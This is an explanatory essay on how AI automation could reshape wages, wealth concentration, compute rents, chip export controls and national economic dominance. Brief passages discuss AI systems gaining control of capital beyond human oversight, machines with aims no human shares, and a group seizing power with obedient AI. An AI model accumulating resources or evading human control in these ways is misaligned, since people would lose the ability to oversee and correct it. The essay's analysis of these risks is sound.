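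Wages might fall at first even if robots were too expensive to replace manual workers. If AI took over most office work within a few years, office workers would look for manual jobs faster than firms could build the workshops and equipment to employ them productively. Korinek and Suh describe this kind of case as a "bout of automation", in which wages recover only after years of investment. The recovery could end once robots got cheap enough. If a robot could do an electrician's work for $30,000 a year, few electricians could earn much more than that.

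## Who would own the capital, and whether wealth would keep concentrating

If labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, people's incomes will depend almost entirely on what they own. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that a few people would then end up owning nearly everything unless governments stopped it. (Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster. Philip Trammell is the economist who doubts that a million AI researchers could usefully work at once.)

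They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality grows from one generation to the next unless redistribution, wars or reckless heirs interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They argue that full automation would remove the force that has limited capital's share of income. The rich would go on saving more and earning higher returns than everyone else, and the accidents that used to break up fortunes would become rarer.

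### Why capital didn't take over before

In *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2015), Piketty sums up his mechanism for wealth concentration as r > g, where r is the return on capital and g is the economy's growth rate. If r is 5%, g is 2% and a family reinvests all its returns on capital, its fortune doubles relative to the average income about every 24 years.

Saving by the rich makes incomes more unequal only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above 1. Suppose capital earns 40% of income and all owners double their holdings. If σ is 0.5, there are soon too few workers to use the extra machines, so the owners' total income falls by 22% while wages rise by 56%. If σ is 2, the owners' income rises by 65% and wages by only 17%.

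Piketty thought σ, which measures how easily capital can replace labor, was above 1. Trammell and Patel agree with most economists that it has been below 1, and cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. They say Piketty's only evidence for a high σ comes from Britain and France in the mid-20th century, when both countries had unusually little capital relative to output. If σ were below 1, this scarcity should have raised capital's share of income, but the share dipped. The economist Matthew Rognlie found that the anomaly disappears after excluding housing and correcting for depreciation and prices. Trammell and Patel add that if machines could already replace workers as easily as a σ above 1 implies, each new technology would have permanently raised the growth rate, which has instead been roughly steady.

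Piketty's own data also fit their reading. He reports that wealth is much less concentrated than a century ago, even though total private wealth has recovered relative to national income since the world wars. But heavier taxes and regulation could also explain the lower concentration.

### Does capital's share have to reach 100%?

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines are plentiful and can make everything people want, or a close substitute for it. Extra machines then stay useful however many there already are, and capital's share of income rises towards 100%.

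In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects that capital's rising share could stop well short of that. He explains that people stop adding capital once an extra machine earns less than the return savers require plus the value the machine loses each year. Fast progress raises this required return because it makes machines obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, each new machine has to earn at least 33% a year, no matter how many already exist. If returns fell below the required level, capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

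The hurdle seems low compared with estimates of how fast machines could copy themselves. Binder calculates that the capital stock would double in about a year, even after replacing everything that wears out. Obsolescence can also raise the return on new investment. If the price of a robot that does $60,000 worth of work a year falls from $60,000 to $45,000, its owner loses $15,000, but the next dollar invested earns a third more than before.

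Albrecht's argument about "forever" is stronger, since limited land or energy would eventually lower returns. But long before then, most income would go to the owners of capital. In the earlier example with σ at 2, labour's share fell to 13% after a hundredfold increase in capital per worker, which takes fewer than seven doublings. If ownership stayed as it is, an economy in which capital earns 80% of income would be far more unequal than today's.

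### Who owns what now

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

If wages disappeared and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest that any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

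Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher because the rich own more of the assets that automation would make productive. For public stocks, they calculate a Gini coefficient of 0.9 by assuming equal ownership within each of the groups below, and they think the true figure is probably well above that:

| American households, by wealth | Share of public stocks in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
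| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. A cheap house doesn't help make chips or robots, and the very rich won't want to live in it. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, because a house's value comes mostly from the building or from having other people nearby.

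From this starting point, if everyone saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no losses, inequality would stay the same, perhaps at a Gini coefficient of 0.95. It would keep growing only if some people saved a larger fraction or earned a higher return than others.

### Small differences at high returns

Suppose two people start with equal fortunes and earn 50% a year. One saves 90% of the income and the other 60%, so their wealth grows by 45% and 30% a year. After 20 years, the first is about nine times as rich as the second. The same saving habits matter much less at today's returns:

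| Return | Growth if saving 90% | Growth if saving 60% | Ratio after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 3% | 1.3 |
| 20% | 18% | 12% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 45% | 30% | 8.9 |

At a 5% return, the ratio would take about 150 years to reach nine. At a 50% return, even the poorer of the two would become much richer, with their wealth growing about 190-fold in 20 years.

Studies find that the rich save more than the poor. Trammell and Patel's argument doesn't depend on this continuing, because if some people persistently save more than others, for whatever reason, they will eventually become the rich.

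Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, doubted in a June 2026 interview with Patel that many people want wealth for its own sake. He said tycoons have mostly wanted admiration and have spent their money on things like libraries. He argued that if people had enough of what machines make, returns would fall and the rich would spend more, some of it on services from other people. Trammell agreed that labour's share of income might then stay high, but argued that the few people who never have enough would save the most and end up with most of the wealth. They would spend it on machines, so capital's share would still rise towards 100%. Imas had no answer to the possibility that a few such people could be enough to cause this.

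That makes the saving premise fairly strong over the long run, but how long unusual savers take to own a large share of wealth depends on how rare they are. If they start with 1% of all wealth and gain on everyone else at the rate in the 50% example, they will own half of it after about 42 years. At a 5% return, it would take more than 300 years.

### Can the rich keep earning higher returns?

Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, and he attributed this to better managers and access to more investments. AI might make good financial advice cheap, but Trammell and Patel expect another advantage of the rich to last longer: being able to invest in companies before they go public. Young companies often grow fastest while they are still private.

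In the United States, privately held companies' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in recent years. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of assets such as unpublished technology. Small investors can't easily judge what these assets are worth, and a company that explains them in public gives away its secrets. Extreme inequality would also give companies less reason to go public, since a company gains little from access to millions of small investors who own almost nothing.

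This is the weakest of the premises, and Trammell has since softened it. In the June interview, he said that more than 80% of the value of American companies above a tiny size was still in publicly traded companies, and guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier. He also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long. If the most valuable AI companies go public, a small saver can from then on earn nearly the same return on them as a billionaire. The gains from before the listing will already have gone to founders, employees and private investors.

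Wealth would keep concentrating if richer people either earned higher returns than others or saved a larger share of their income. If they did neither, inequality would be high but stable.

### What used to break up fortunes

Today, young people save from their wages and own capital by the time they retire, so each generation builds up its own wealth. Without wages, young people would have nothing to save except gifts and inheritances. An heir who spent the family fortune couldn't earn it back, and neither could the heir's children.

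A model by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, helps to show what happens to inequality as wages matter less. Now and then a household suffers a "dissipation shock", which wipes out its assets and leaves it with only its wages. Families that avoid these shocks keep getting richer. In the long run,

inequality at the top = (growth rate of a surviving fortune) ÷ (yearly rate of shocks) = α,

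where α is capital's share of income after depreciation. Among people who earn the same wage, the richest 1% receive a fraction 0.01^(1−α) of all income. That is 2.5% if α is 0.2, 25% if it is 0.7, and 63% if it is 0.9. As α approaches 1, the fraction approaches 100%.

The rate of shocks doesn't affect the result, because when fortunes vanish more often, capital becomes scarcer, returns rise, and the surviving fortunes grow faster. In this model, inequality becomes extreme as wages disappear even if heirs are as reckless as ever, so Trammell and Patel may not need their premise that shocks will fade. Wages limit inequality in the model by letting families who lose everything start again. A tax that gave capital to people who had none would also let them start again, so it would limit inequality even though more frequent shocks would not.

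The simple version of the model underestimates inequality at the top, putting it at about 0.2 when the American figure is around 0.7. A version with riskier investments does better. When Moll and colleagues used it to simulate the automation of routine jobs since 1980, it produced about 75% of the observed rise in inequality at the top. Partial automation may therefore have been concentrating income for decades.

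Trammell and Patel also expect owners to use "commitment technology", meaning anything that stops heirs or managers from spending the money. Family trusts already do this. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but a foundation that earned a 50% annual return would still grow by about 45% a year. Owners might also live much longer, which would leave fewer heirs to squander the money.

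Such trusts last only as long as the law allows them. Most Western countries once had a stronger device, the fee tail, which kept land in a family by stopping each heir from selling it. They abolished it one to two centuries ago. A legislature could abolish trusts too if voters still controlled it.

### The Kelly rule

An owner who saves a lot can still lose everything on bad investments. The Kelly rule gives the amount of risk that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which roughly means the fastest growth an investor can count on in the long run.

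Suppose an investor can put any fraction of their wealth each year into a venture that has an even chance of tripling the money or losing all of it. On average, each dollar invested becomes $1.50. The Kelly rule says to invest a quarter:

| Fraction invested each year | After one good and one bad year | Typical growth |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 | 6% a year |
| 50% | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | none |
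| 100% | 3 × 0 = 0 | ruin |

According to Trammell and Patel, if everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, people who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth. If the rich can make better investments than everyone else, only people who start out rich can be in that group.

It could take a long time, however, for careful investors to end up the richest. Suppose 1,000 people each bet everything they have every year, with independent, even chances of tripling their money or losing it all. After ten years, about one of them would still have any money, and that person would be about 59,000 times as rich as at the start. After 20 years, probably all of them would be ruined. So for a decade or so, the richest person might be a lucky gambler rather than a careful investor. Trammell and Patel therefore say that people who start out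 poor but want a large share of future wealth should take unusually big risks, even though most of them will lose everything.

On their account, the eventual owners would therefore be the people who start out richest, save the most, invest closest to the Kelly rule, and do most to stop themselves and their heirs from changing course.

### Machines that inherit their owners' aims

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion more than a decade earlier. Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, begins with a simple model in which people use today's resources to produce tomorrow's, and whoever controls the first controls the second. Someone who owned 1% of the world and reinvested everything would own at least 1% of it indefinitely. He gives four reasons why the world hasn't worked like this, and argues that machine intelligence could reverse each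 of them:

| Why large holdings fade today | What machine intelligence could change |
|---|---|
| Children don't reliably share their parents' values | Owners can choose the values of new machines |
| Wages take most of output, so 1% of capital earns only about 0.3% of it | Machines do the work, so 1% of capital earns about 1% |
| Governments tax or seize large fortunes | Machines may win political representation and vote for their owners' values |
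| Owners die, and their successors have different aims | A machine with the owner's exact aims can manage the wealth forever |

Christiano is mainly interested in which values control resources, rather than which people do. If a religious movement owned 5% of the world's machines and gave them its beliefs, the machines could keep using 5% of the world's resources according to those beliefs long after the founders had died. His argument also doesn't require rich and poor people to save at different rates. He argues that early holdings persist because patient owners can finally control what comes after them.

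The political row of the table is the least convincing, because even if machines could vote, people might refuse to give 1% of the votes to copies of one owner's machine. Christiano called his overall conclusion plausible but "very far from certain". The argument also depends on owners being able to set their machines' values. If they can't, he warns, influence could pass to machines with aims that no human shares.

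That possibility is central to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's criticism in *Dos Capital*. He accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but says they assume, without stating it, that people will survive, remain the main owners of capital, and keep making sensible decisions among minds far more capable than theirs. In his view, they also assume that governments and machines will respect existing property claims indefinitely, which a later section examines.

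His best question is why AI systems wouldn't own the capital themselves. Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts to grow because they can save patiently for centuries, and an AI system with its own property could do that even better. By their reasoning about saving, it would eventually own most of the world. If the law keeps AI systems from owning anything, people remain the legal owners, but they may have little control if they can't follow what the machines are doing. Trammell and Patel's result is therefore best read as a forecast of how wealth would be divided among people if people kept it.

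### Does trade undo early ownership?

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) are more hopeful in *Liberalism Forever*. They point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. They argue that trade moves resources to whoever can use them best, regardless of who owned them first. An owner who holds out for a better price encourages others to invent substitutes. Governments can also break up companies that become too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

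Trade changes what people own more than how much they own. If Rockefeller sells an oil field for its market price of $1 billion, somebody else gets the field, but he still has $1 billion. Families like his never came to own most of the economy because they spent the money, gave it away, or invested it in the wrong things. Patel suggests that before index funds, it was very hard to make a fortune grow as fast as the whole economy, because a few companies that nobody could identify in advance produced most of the growth.

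The stronger part of Goldstein and Salib's reply is about invention. New products have repeatedly made old assets less valuable, and much of the gain has gone to founders and employees who started with little capital. But those people earned their share through their work and ideas. Trammell and Patel expect people to lose this way of gaining wealth once machines that somebody already owns do the work of entrepreneurs. New companies would still replace old ones, but the same investors could own both. Goldstein and Salib's history is therefore encouraging for as long as people still invent things, but much less so after that.

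### Taxing capital before wages disappear

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep wealth and pre-tax income from becoming extremely unequal. Albrecht replies that, during the transition, such a tax could hurt the workers it is meant to help. If savers insist on a fixed after-tax return, the tax makes them save less until the pre-tax return has risen enough to compensate them. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall.

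Suppose output follows the Cobb-Douglas function with α at one third, capital doesn't wear out, and the government takes half of all income from capital. The return before tax has to double to keep the return after tax the same, so the capital stock eventually shrinks by 65%, and wages fall by 29%. Even if workers received all the tax revenue, they would have about 12% less than before the tax.

Albrecht also sees a contradiction in the essay. Capital can accumulate explosively only if owners respond strongly to returns, but a tax on capital falls on owners only if they respond weakly. If every country charged the same rate, owners couldn't avoid the tax by moving capital abroad, but they could still save less.

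His result depends on savers refusing to accept a lower return, however long they have to adjust. In Moll and colleagues' model, the supply of capital responds less to returns, so owners would bear part of the tax. His result also depends on wages being a large part of workers' income. When people earn almost nothing from work, lower wages barely affect them, and any transfer makes them better off. The tax could therefore harm workers early in the transition but be their main source of income at the end. Trammell and Patel accept that it would slow growth even then, because saving limits how fast an automated economy can grow. A later section compares taxes on capital with the alternatives.

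Zvi doubts that inequality among people would be a problem in itself. He argues that in a world that rich, a very small tax would let everyone live in luxury, and he would be happy to have a thousand times his present wealth while other people owned galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026) rejects that trade-off. It responds to a scenario in which wealth from before AGI turns into permanent property in space, leaving an underclass that is rich by today's standards but can never catch up.

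Zvi takes the link between wealth and power more seriously. People who owned nearly everything could use their money to influence elections and buy news media, and might then block even the small tax that everyone else depended on.

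## Compute as the scarce input, and who collects the income from it

AI systems earn no wages, so customers' payments for their work go to the companies that supply them, including the model developer, the data centre owner and the chip maker. Each company's share depends mostly on how hard it is to replace, and in 2026 chips were in short supply.

### Why compute becomes a form of labour

When AI does the work, the size of its workforce is

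AI workers = chips × workers per chip.

Workers per chip measures software efficiency, and doubling it adds as much labour as doubling the number of chips. Training efficiency, a related measure, has improved quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a language model as good as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The compute needed to run models needn't fall at the same rate.

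Suppose each chip runs two AI workers that each earn $10 an hour, so the chip earns $20 an hour. New software doubles the number of workers per chip, while the number of chips stays fixed. The price of AI work has to fall until customers buy twice as much of it. How far it falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price drops by 1%.

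| Price elasticity of demand | New price of an hour of AI work | What a chip earns per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.50 | $10 |
| 1 | $5 | $20 |
| 2 | $7.07 | $28.28 |
| Unlimited | $10 | $40 |

Better software makes chips more valuable if the elasticity of demand for AI work is above 1, and less valuable if it is below 1. Demand could be almost unlimited in the first years of AGI, when AI workers are few and can find work by charging slightly less than people do. As their number grows, the price of their work falls, which lowers the wages of the people they can replace.

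So far chips have become more valuable. The hourly price of renting one rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), although the world's stock of AI compute had roughly tripled the year before. This price rise doesn't measure the elasticity, because AI also got better at coding and other work, which raised demand at every price. High rents also encourage companies to make more chips, so rents stay high only while production can't keep up with demand.

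### Where a dollar goes

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion of it on compute and infrastructure, both for research and for serving customers, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. That is 58 cents of each dollar, up from 48 cents a quarter earlier. Other costs came to about 45 cents, including 12 cents to match employees' charitable donations, so the company lost 3 cents on each dollar.

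The 58 cents go mainly to the owners of data centres, who pay for chips, buildings, loans and electricity. Electricity is a small part of the total. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, while the capacity of its data centres rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Running the midpoint, 1.25 gigawatts, all year at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour would cost about $0.8 billion, or 5% of its compute spending. At the same ratio, energy suppliers would get about 3 cents of each dollar paid to Anthropic.

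The other 55 cents are harder to divide, because the split between data centre owners and chip companies depends on who designed the chips. Google runs about three quarters of its compute on chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, so it keeps profit that other large cloud companies pay to Nvidia. A supplier that nobody can replace can charge a high price even if its part is small. *AI’s Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that some countries will gain influence in this way without gaining much from AI in general.

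A law firm that pays $1 for AI work that a person would have done for $3 is $2 better off. This $2 is the user's surplus, and it is in addition to the $1 that the firm pays.

### How competition changes the split

Suppose the same $3 job needs 60 cents' worth of compute when chips are plentiful. These illustrative figures show who might get the $3:

| Market | Price | User | Developer or host | Compute suppliers |
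|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $2.90 | $0.10 | $2.30 | $0.60 |
| Several close rivals | $1.00 | $2.00 | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| Cheap open models | $0.65 | $2.35 | $0.05 | $0.60 |
| Cheap open models, scarce chips | $2.65 | $0.35 | $0.05 | $2.60 |

A developer with no rivals can charge almost as much as a person would for the same work. Developers with similar models undercut each other until the price covers little more than compute and the cost of developing the model. Anyone with enough chips can run an open model, so a company that hosts one can charge only a small fee. But when chips are scarce, customers bid against each other for them, and the chips' owners collect most of what a developer with no rivals would have earned.

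Anthropic faced both competition and scarce chips in 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's stock market filing that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. The company also bought about $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts. According to the filing, this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute on multi-year contracts. Anthropic's operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and donations, fell from 19% to 15%.

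Some of the rent from scarce compute goes to a competing AI developer. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Open models are taking business from the leading developers. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an open model from Moonshot, a Chinese developer, instead of relying entirely on Claude.

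### Who holds the world's AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. All five are American, and other American companies, such as xAI, owned some of the rest, so companies from all other countries, including China, together owned less than 29%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner rather than by location, and leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total.

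The companies that develop the leading models are often tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each developer was using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Share of working AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
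| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The shares are based on a world total of 16 million working H100 equivalents. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, the total is closer to 12 million, and the five developers together used about half of it instead of 38%.

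OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples, so they would be using about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output, so Epoch AI doubts that supply could quadruple every year unless AI greatly sped up economic growth.

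### Who gets compute when there isn't enough

Most compute goes to whoever pays most, but much of the bidding happens years in advance. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, with about half due before 2031 and almost all the rest by 2045. These contracts protect Anthropic from rising rents, but it still has to pay if demand is lower than expected. They also leave less compute for companies that arrive later.

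Developers also keep some compute for themselves. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training, and the rest to serve customers. A developer weighs what a chip would earn from customers against the value of faster research. If AI systems became much better at AI research, developers might move chips from serving customers to research, and AI work could become more expensive for everyone else during an intelligence explosion.

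A government can also require companies to serve it first. The US Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the president could make companies fill defence orders before others. If such a power were applied to data centres, the military could get compute without outbidding other customers, who would have to wait or pay more.

Export licences determine who may bid for compute. The United States already restricted sales of its best chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 blocked much of this access. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that licenses exports, announced it as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on sales.

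The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, less than 0.05% of what OpenAI was using. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

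Suppliers were rationing chips before the rule came out. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and that black-market prices for a rack of its B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. A week after the rule took effect, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that sellers were refusing to supply cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms. That is stricter than the rule, which has a threshold and allows licences.

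Limits on chip exports to China change who profits from scarce chips. Because fewer buyers compete for them, American developers may pay less for compute, and data centre owners may earn less from it. Smugglers collect the difference between the legal price and what Chinese buyers will pay.

### Owning a company without controlling it

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so small savers can now share in its profits. They can't control it. The company has five classes of common stock and sells only one of them to the public, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, sets out the arrangement from the final prospectus:

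| Holding | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| One Class F share, held by the seven founders' company | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| Class A shares, including those sold to the public | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| Class N shares, including Amazon's and Google's | Yes | None on general matters |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the founders' single share is enough to win it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors, elects the other four. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but have no say in electing any of the directors.

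Amazon and Google's influence over Anthropic comes from renting it much of its compute. Suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay the rent. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But a developer that lost its compute would have little left to sell, regardless of how its shareholders voted.

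### Would the first AGI developer collect the value of all wages?

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive and investor, attributes this belief to many heads of AI companies and their backers. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026) puts white-collar wages at about $9 trillion a year in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide. In its stock market filing, SpaceX estimates the market for its products at $28.5 trillion, with about 80% of it in business applications. The world spends only $5–6 trillion on software and IT, so Graylin infers that SpaceX is counting wages as part of that market. This AGI would not need robots, because it would replace only office work.

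The first obstacle would be compute. Trammell and Korinek estimate that a developer with a tenth of the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about a million AI workers, if the software were as efficient as the brain. If each AI worker could do the work of four people on $100,000 a year because it never had to stop, together they would earn $400 billion a year, a little over 1% of the world's white-collar wages. That would still be five times Sacra's estimate of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2026.

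If the developer quadrupled its compute every year, it could do as much office work as all the world's white-collar workers after about three years, or sooner if its software improved. That would double the supply of such work and lower its price, so the developer would earn less than the $30 trillion now paid for it. If the elasticity of demand were 1, total spending would stay the same and the developer would get half, or $15 trillion. If it were 0.5, the developer would get $7.5 trillion. Both figures apply only if people keep working at the lower price.

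It would also have to stay ahead of its rivals for those three years. Graylin expects competition to pass most of the gains to the companies that use AI, and later to their customers. As evidence, he cites a study he co-wrote of 51 successful deployments, in which AI agents that asked people for help only with hard cases raised productivity by a median of 71%. But the study doesn't show who keeps the gain, because a sole developer could raise its price enough to take most of it.

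He also compares AI developers to Cisco, which made networking equipment for the early internet. Cisco's shares lost about 86% of their value after March 2000 and took until December 2025 to recover, although the internet grew as investors had hoped. The comparison is a good warning about the price of AI shares, but it is weaker evidence of who will earn the profits, because Cisco's income recovered.

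Compute suppliers would also want a share of the windfall. If a developer rented month to month, data centre owners would raise its rent as soon as they learned what its model could do, and it would lose much of its gain. A developer with long contracts at the old rents would keep more, so Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments are partly a bet on its own success.

A developer could try to keep more of the gains by using its AI to compete with its customers instead of selling it to them. Anthropic has moved in that direction with Claude for Legal, which reviews contracts. Spellbook, a contract-review company that had been using Claude, responded by moving much of its spending to OpenAI, which it could do only because OpenAI also had a good enough model.

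## Whether one country could outgrow the rest, and what happens to latecomers

A country that is a year ahead of its neighbour today is barely richer for it. If two economies follow the same growth path and one is ahead by a fixed amount of time, then

leader's output ÷ follower's output = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

| Output doubles every | Ratio with a six-month lead | Ratio with a one-year lead |
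|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 |
| 2 months | 8 | 64 |

If growth later slows, the ratio shrinks, because a year's growth is again only a few percent. A follower can also shorten the lead by copying, and a leader can lengthen it by using better AI to speed up its own research.

### Why a larger economy might grow faster

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that the country leading in AI might come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. That might give it what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

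The argument assumes that AGI can do physical as well as cognitive work, so output can buy more labour and growth becomes superexponential. If each country follows the hyperbolic path described earlier, Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t), the country with the larger economy grows faster.

Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and initially grow at 3% and 2% a year. On paper, the leader's output becomes infinite after 33 years and the follower's after 50. After 30 years, the leader produces 600 and the follower 100. The leader's share has risen from 60% to 86%, although the follower has stayed about 17 years behind.

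Full automation alone doesn't make larger economies grow faster. If factories copy themselves with unchanging technology, an economy of any size grows at sA − δ, where s is the share of output saved, A is annual output per unit of capital, and δ is the depreciation rate. If all countries save at the same rate, one with 60% of output keeps 60%. It could pull ahead by saving more. With A at 0.7 and δ at 5%, a country that saves 50% of its output grows 30% a year and one that saves 40% grows 23%, so the first triples in size relative to the second in 20 years. Size helps only if a larger economy can pay for more research and keep the results from everyone else.

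A country with a huge economy also might not be able to dominate one with a small economy. The American economy is already many times as large as Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to Russia, which has nuclear weapons. Forethought sets military questions aside.

### Why a bloc needs more than half of output

The example above leaves out trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, other countries could still trade with each other and, as one larger economy, grow faster than it. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. With that share, it can threaten to stop trading unless it gets terms that keep it ahead, but a country with a smaller share would only hurt itself by carrying out the threat.

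A bare majority is worth much less than a comfortable one. The same equation, with no trade or copying between the two sides, gives these shares:

| Leader's share at the start | After world output grows tenfold | After it grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 55% | 81% |
| 60% | 89% | 99% |
| 73% | 96% | Over 99% |

The first row roughly matches the current position of the United States and its allies. By Forethought's figures, the United States (25%), the European Union (15%), Japan (4%), Britain (3%), Canada (2%) and Australia (1.5%) together produce 50.5% of world output. World output would have to double nearly seven times for their share to reach 81%, and by then waste heat could be limiting growth on Earth.

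The last row shows the share of world output the United States would have if its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's. With the same gain, China would go from about a fifth of world output to two thirds. Forethought chose eightfold because Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Britain is a weak precedent, since its rise took four centuries and never brought it near half of world output. By the time-lead formula, an eightfold gain requires a three-year lead if output doubles every year, or a six-month lead if it doubles every two months.

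### Doing without other countries' products

No country makes everything it needs. For example, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows to produce advanced chips without it. Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third everywhere. A bloc with most of the world's output would still have most of it afterwards, and if its output doubled every year, it would return to its earlier level in about 19 months. The bloc could also decouple gradually, which would slow its growth without shrinking its economy.

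But the losses might not be equal. Suppose the leader starts with 60 of every 100 units of output and loses two thirds of its production, while the others lose only one third of theirs because they have the chipmaking machines. The leader then produces 20 units and the others about 27, so its share falls from 60% to 43%. A country that starts with most of the output can therefore lose its majority if the others make the things that are hardest to replace.

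### How quickly others could copy

The objection Forethought finds most convincing is technological diffusion, the spread of techniques from those who discovered them to those who copy, buy or steal them. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting techniques that already existed. AI methods spread too. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a chart showing that the model did better with more computing time, and this disclosure made similar models easier to build. The Chinese developer DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Rivals can also train on the answers of any model a company sells access to, and can buy a robot and take it apart.

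Companies in the leading country would have good reasons to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a lot by showing German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. If several AI companies competed for this business, the German firms might keep most of the gains. Either way, the robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation of robots there.

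To outgrow the rest, the leading country's government would have to block many such sales, which would make the country poorer at first. Forethought thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort. A small group that had seized power might attempt it, using obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. Or the United States and its allies might extend their limits on chip exports into a wider effort to outgrow authoritarian countries.

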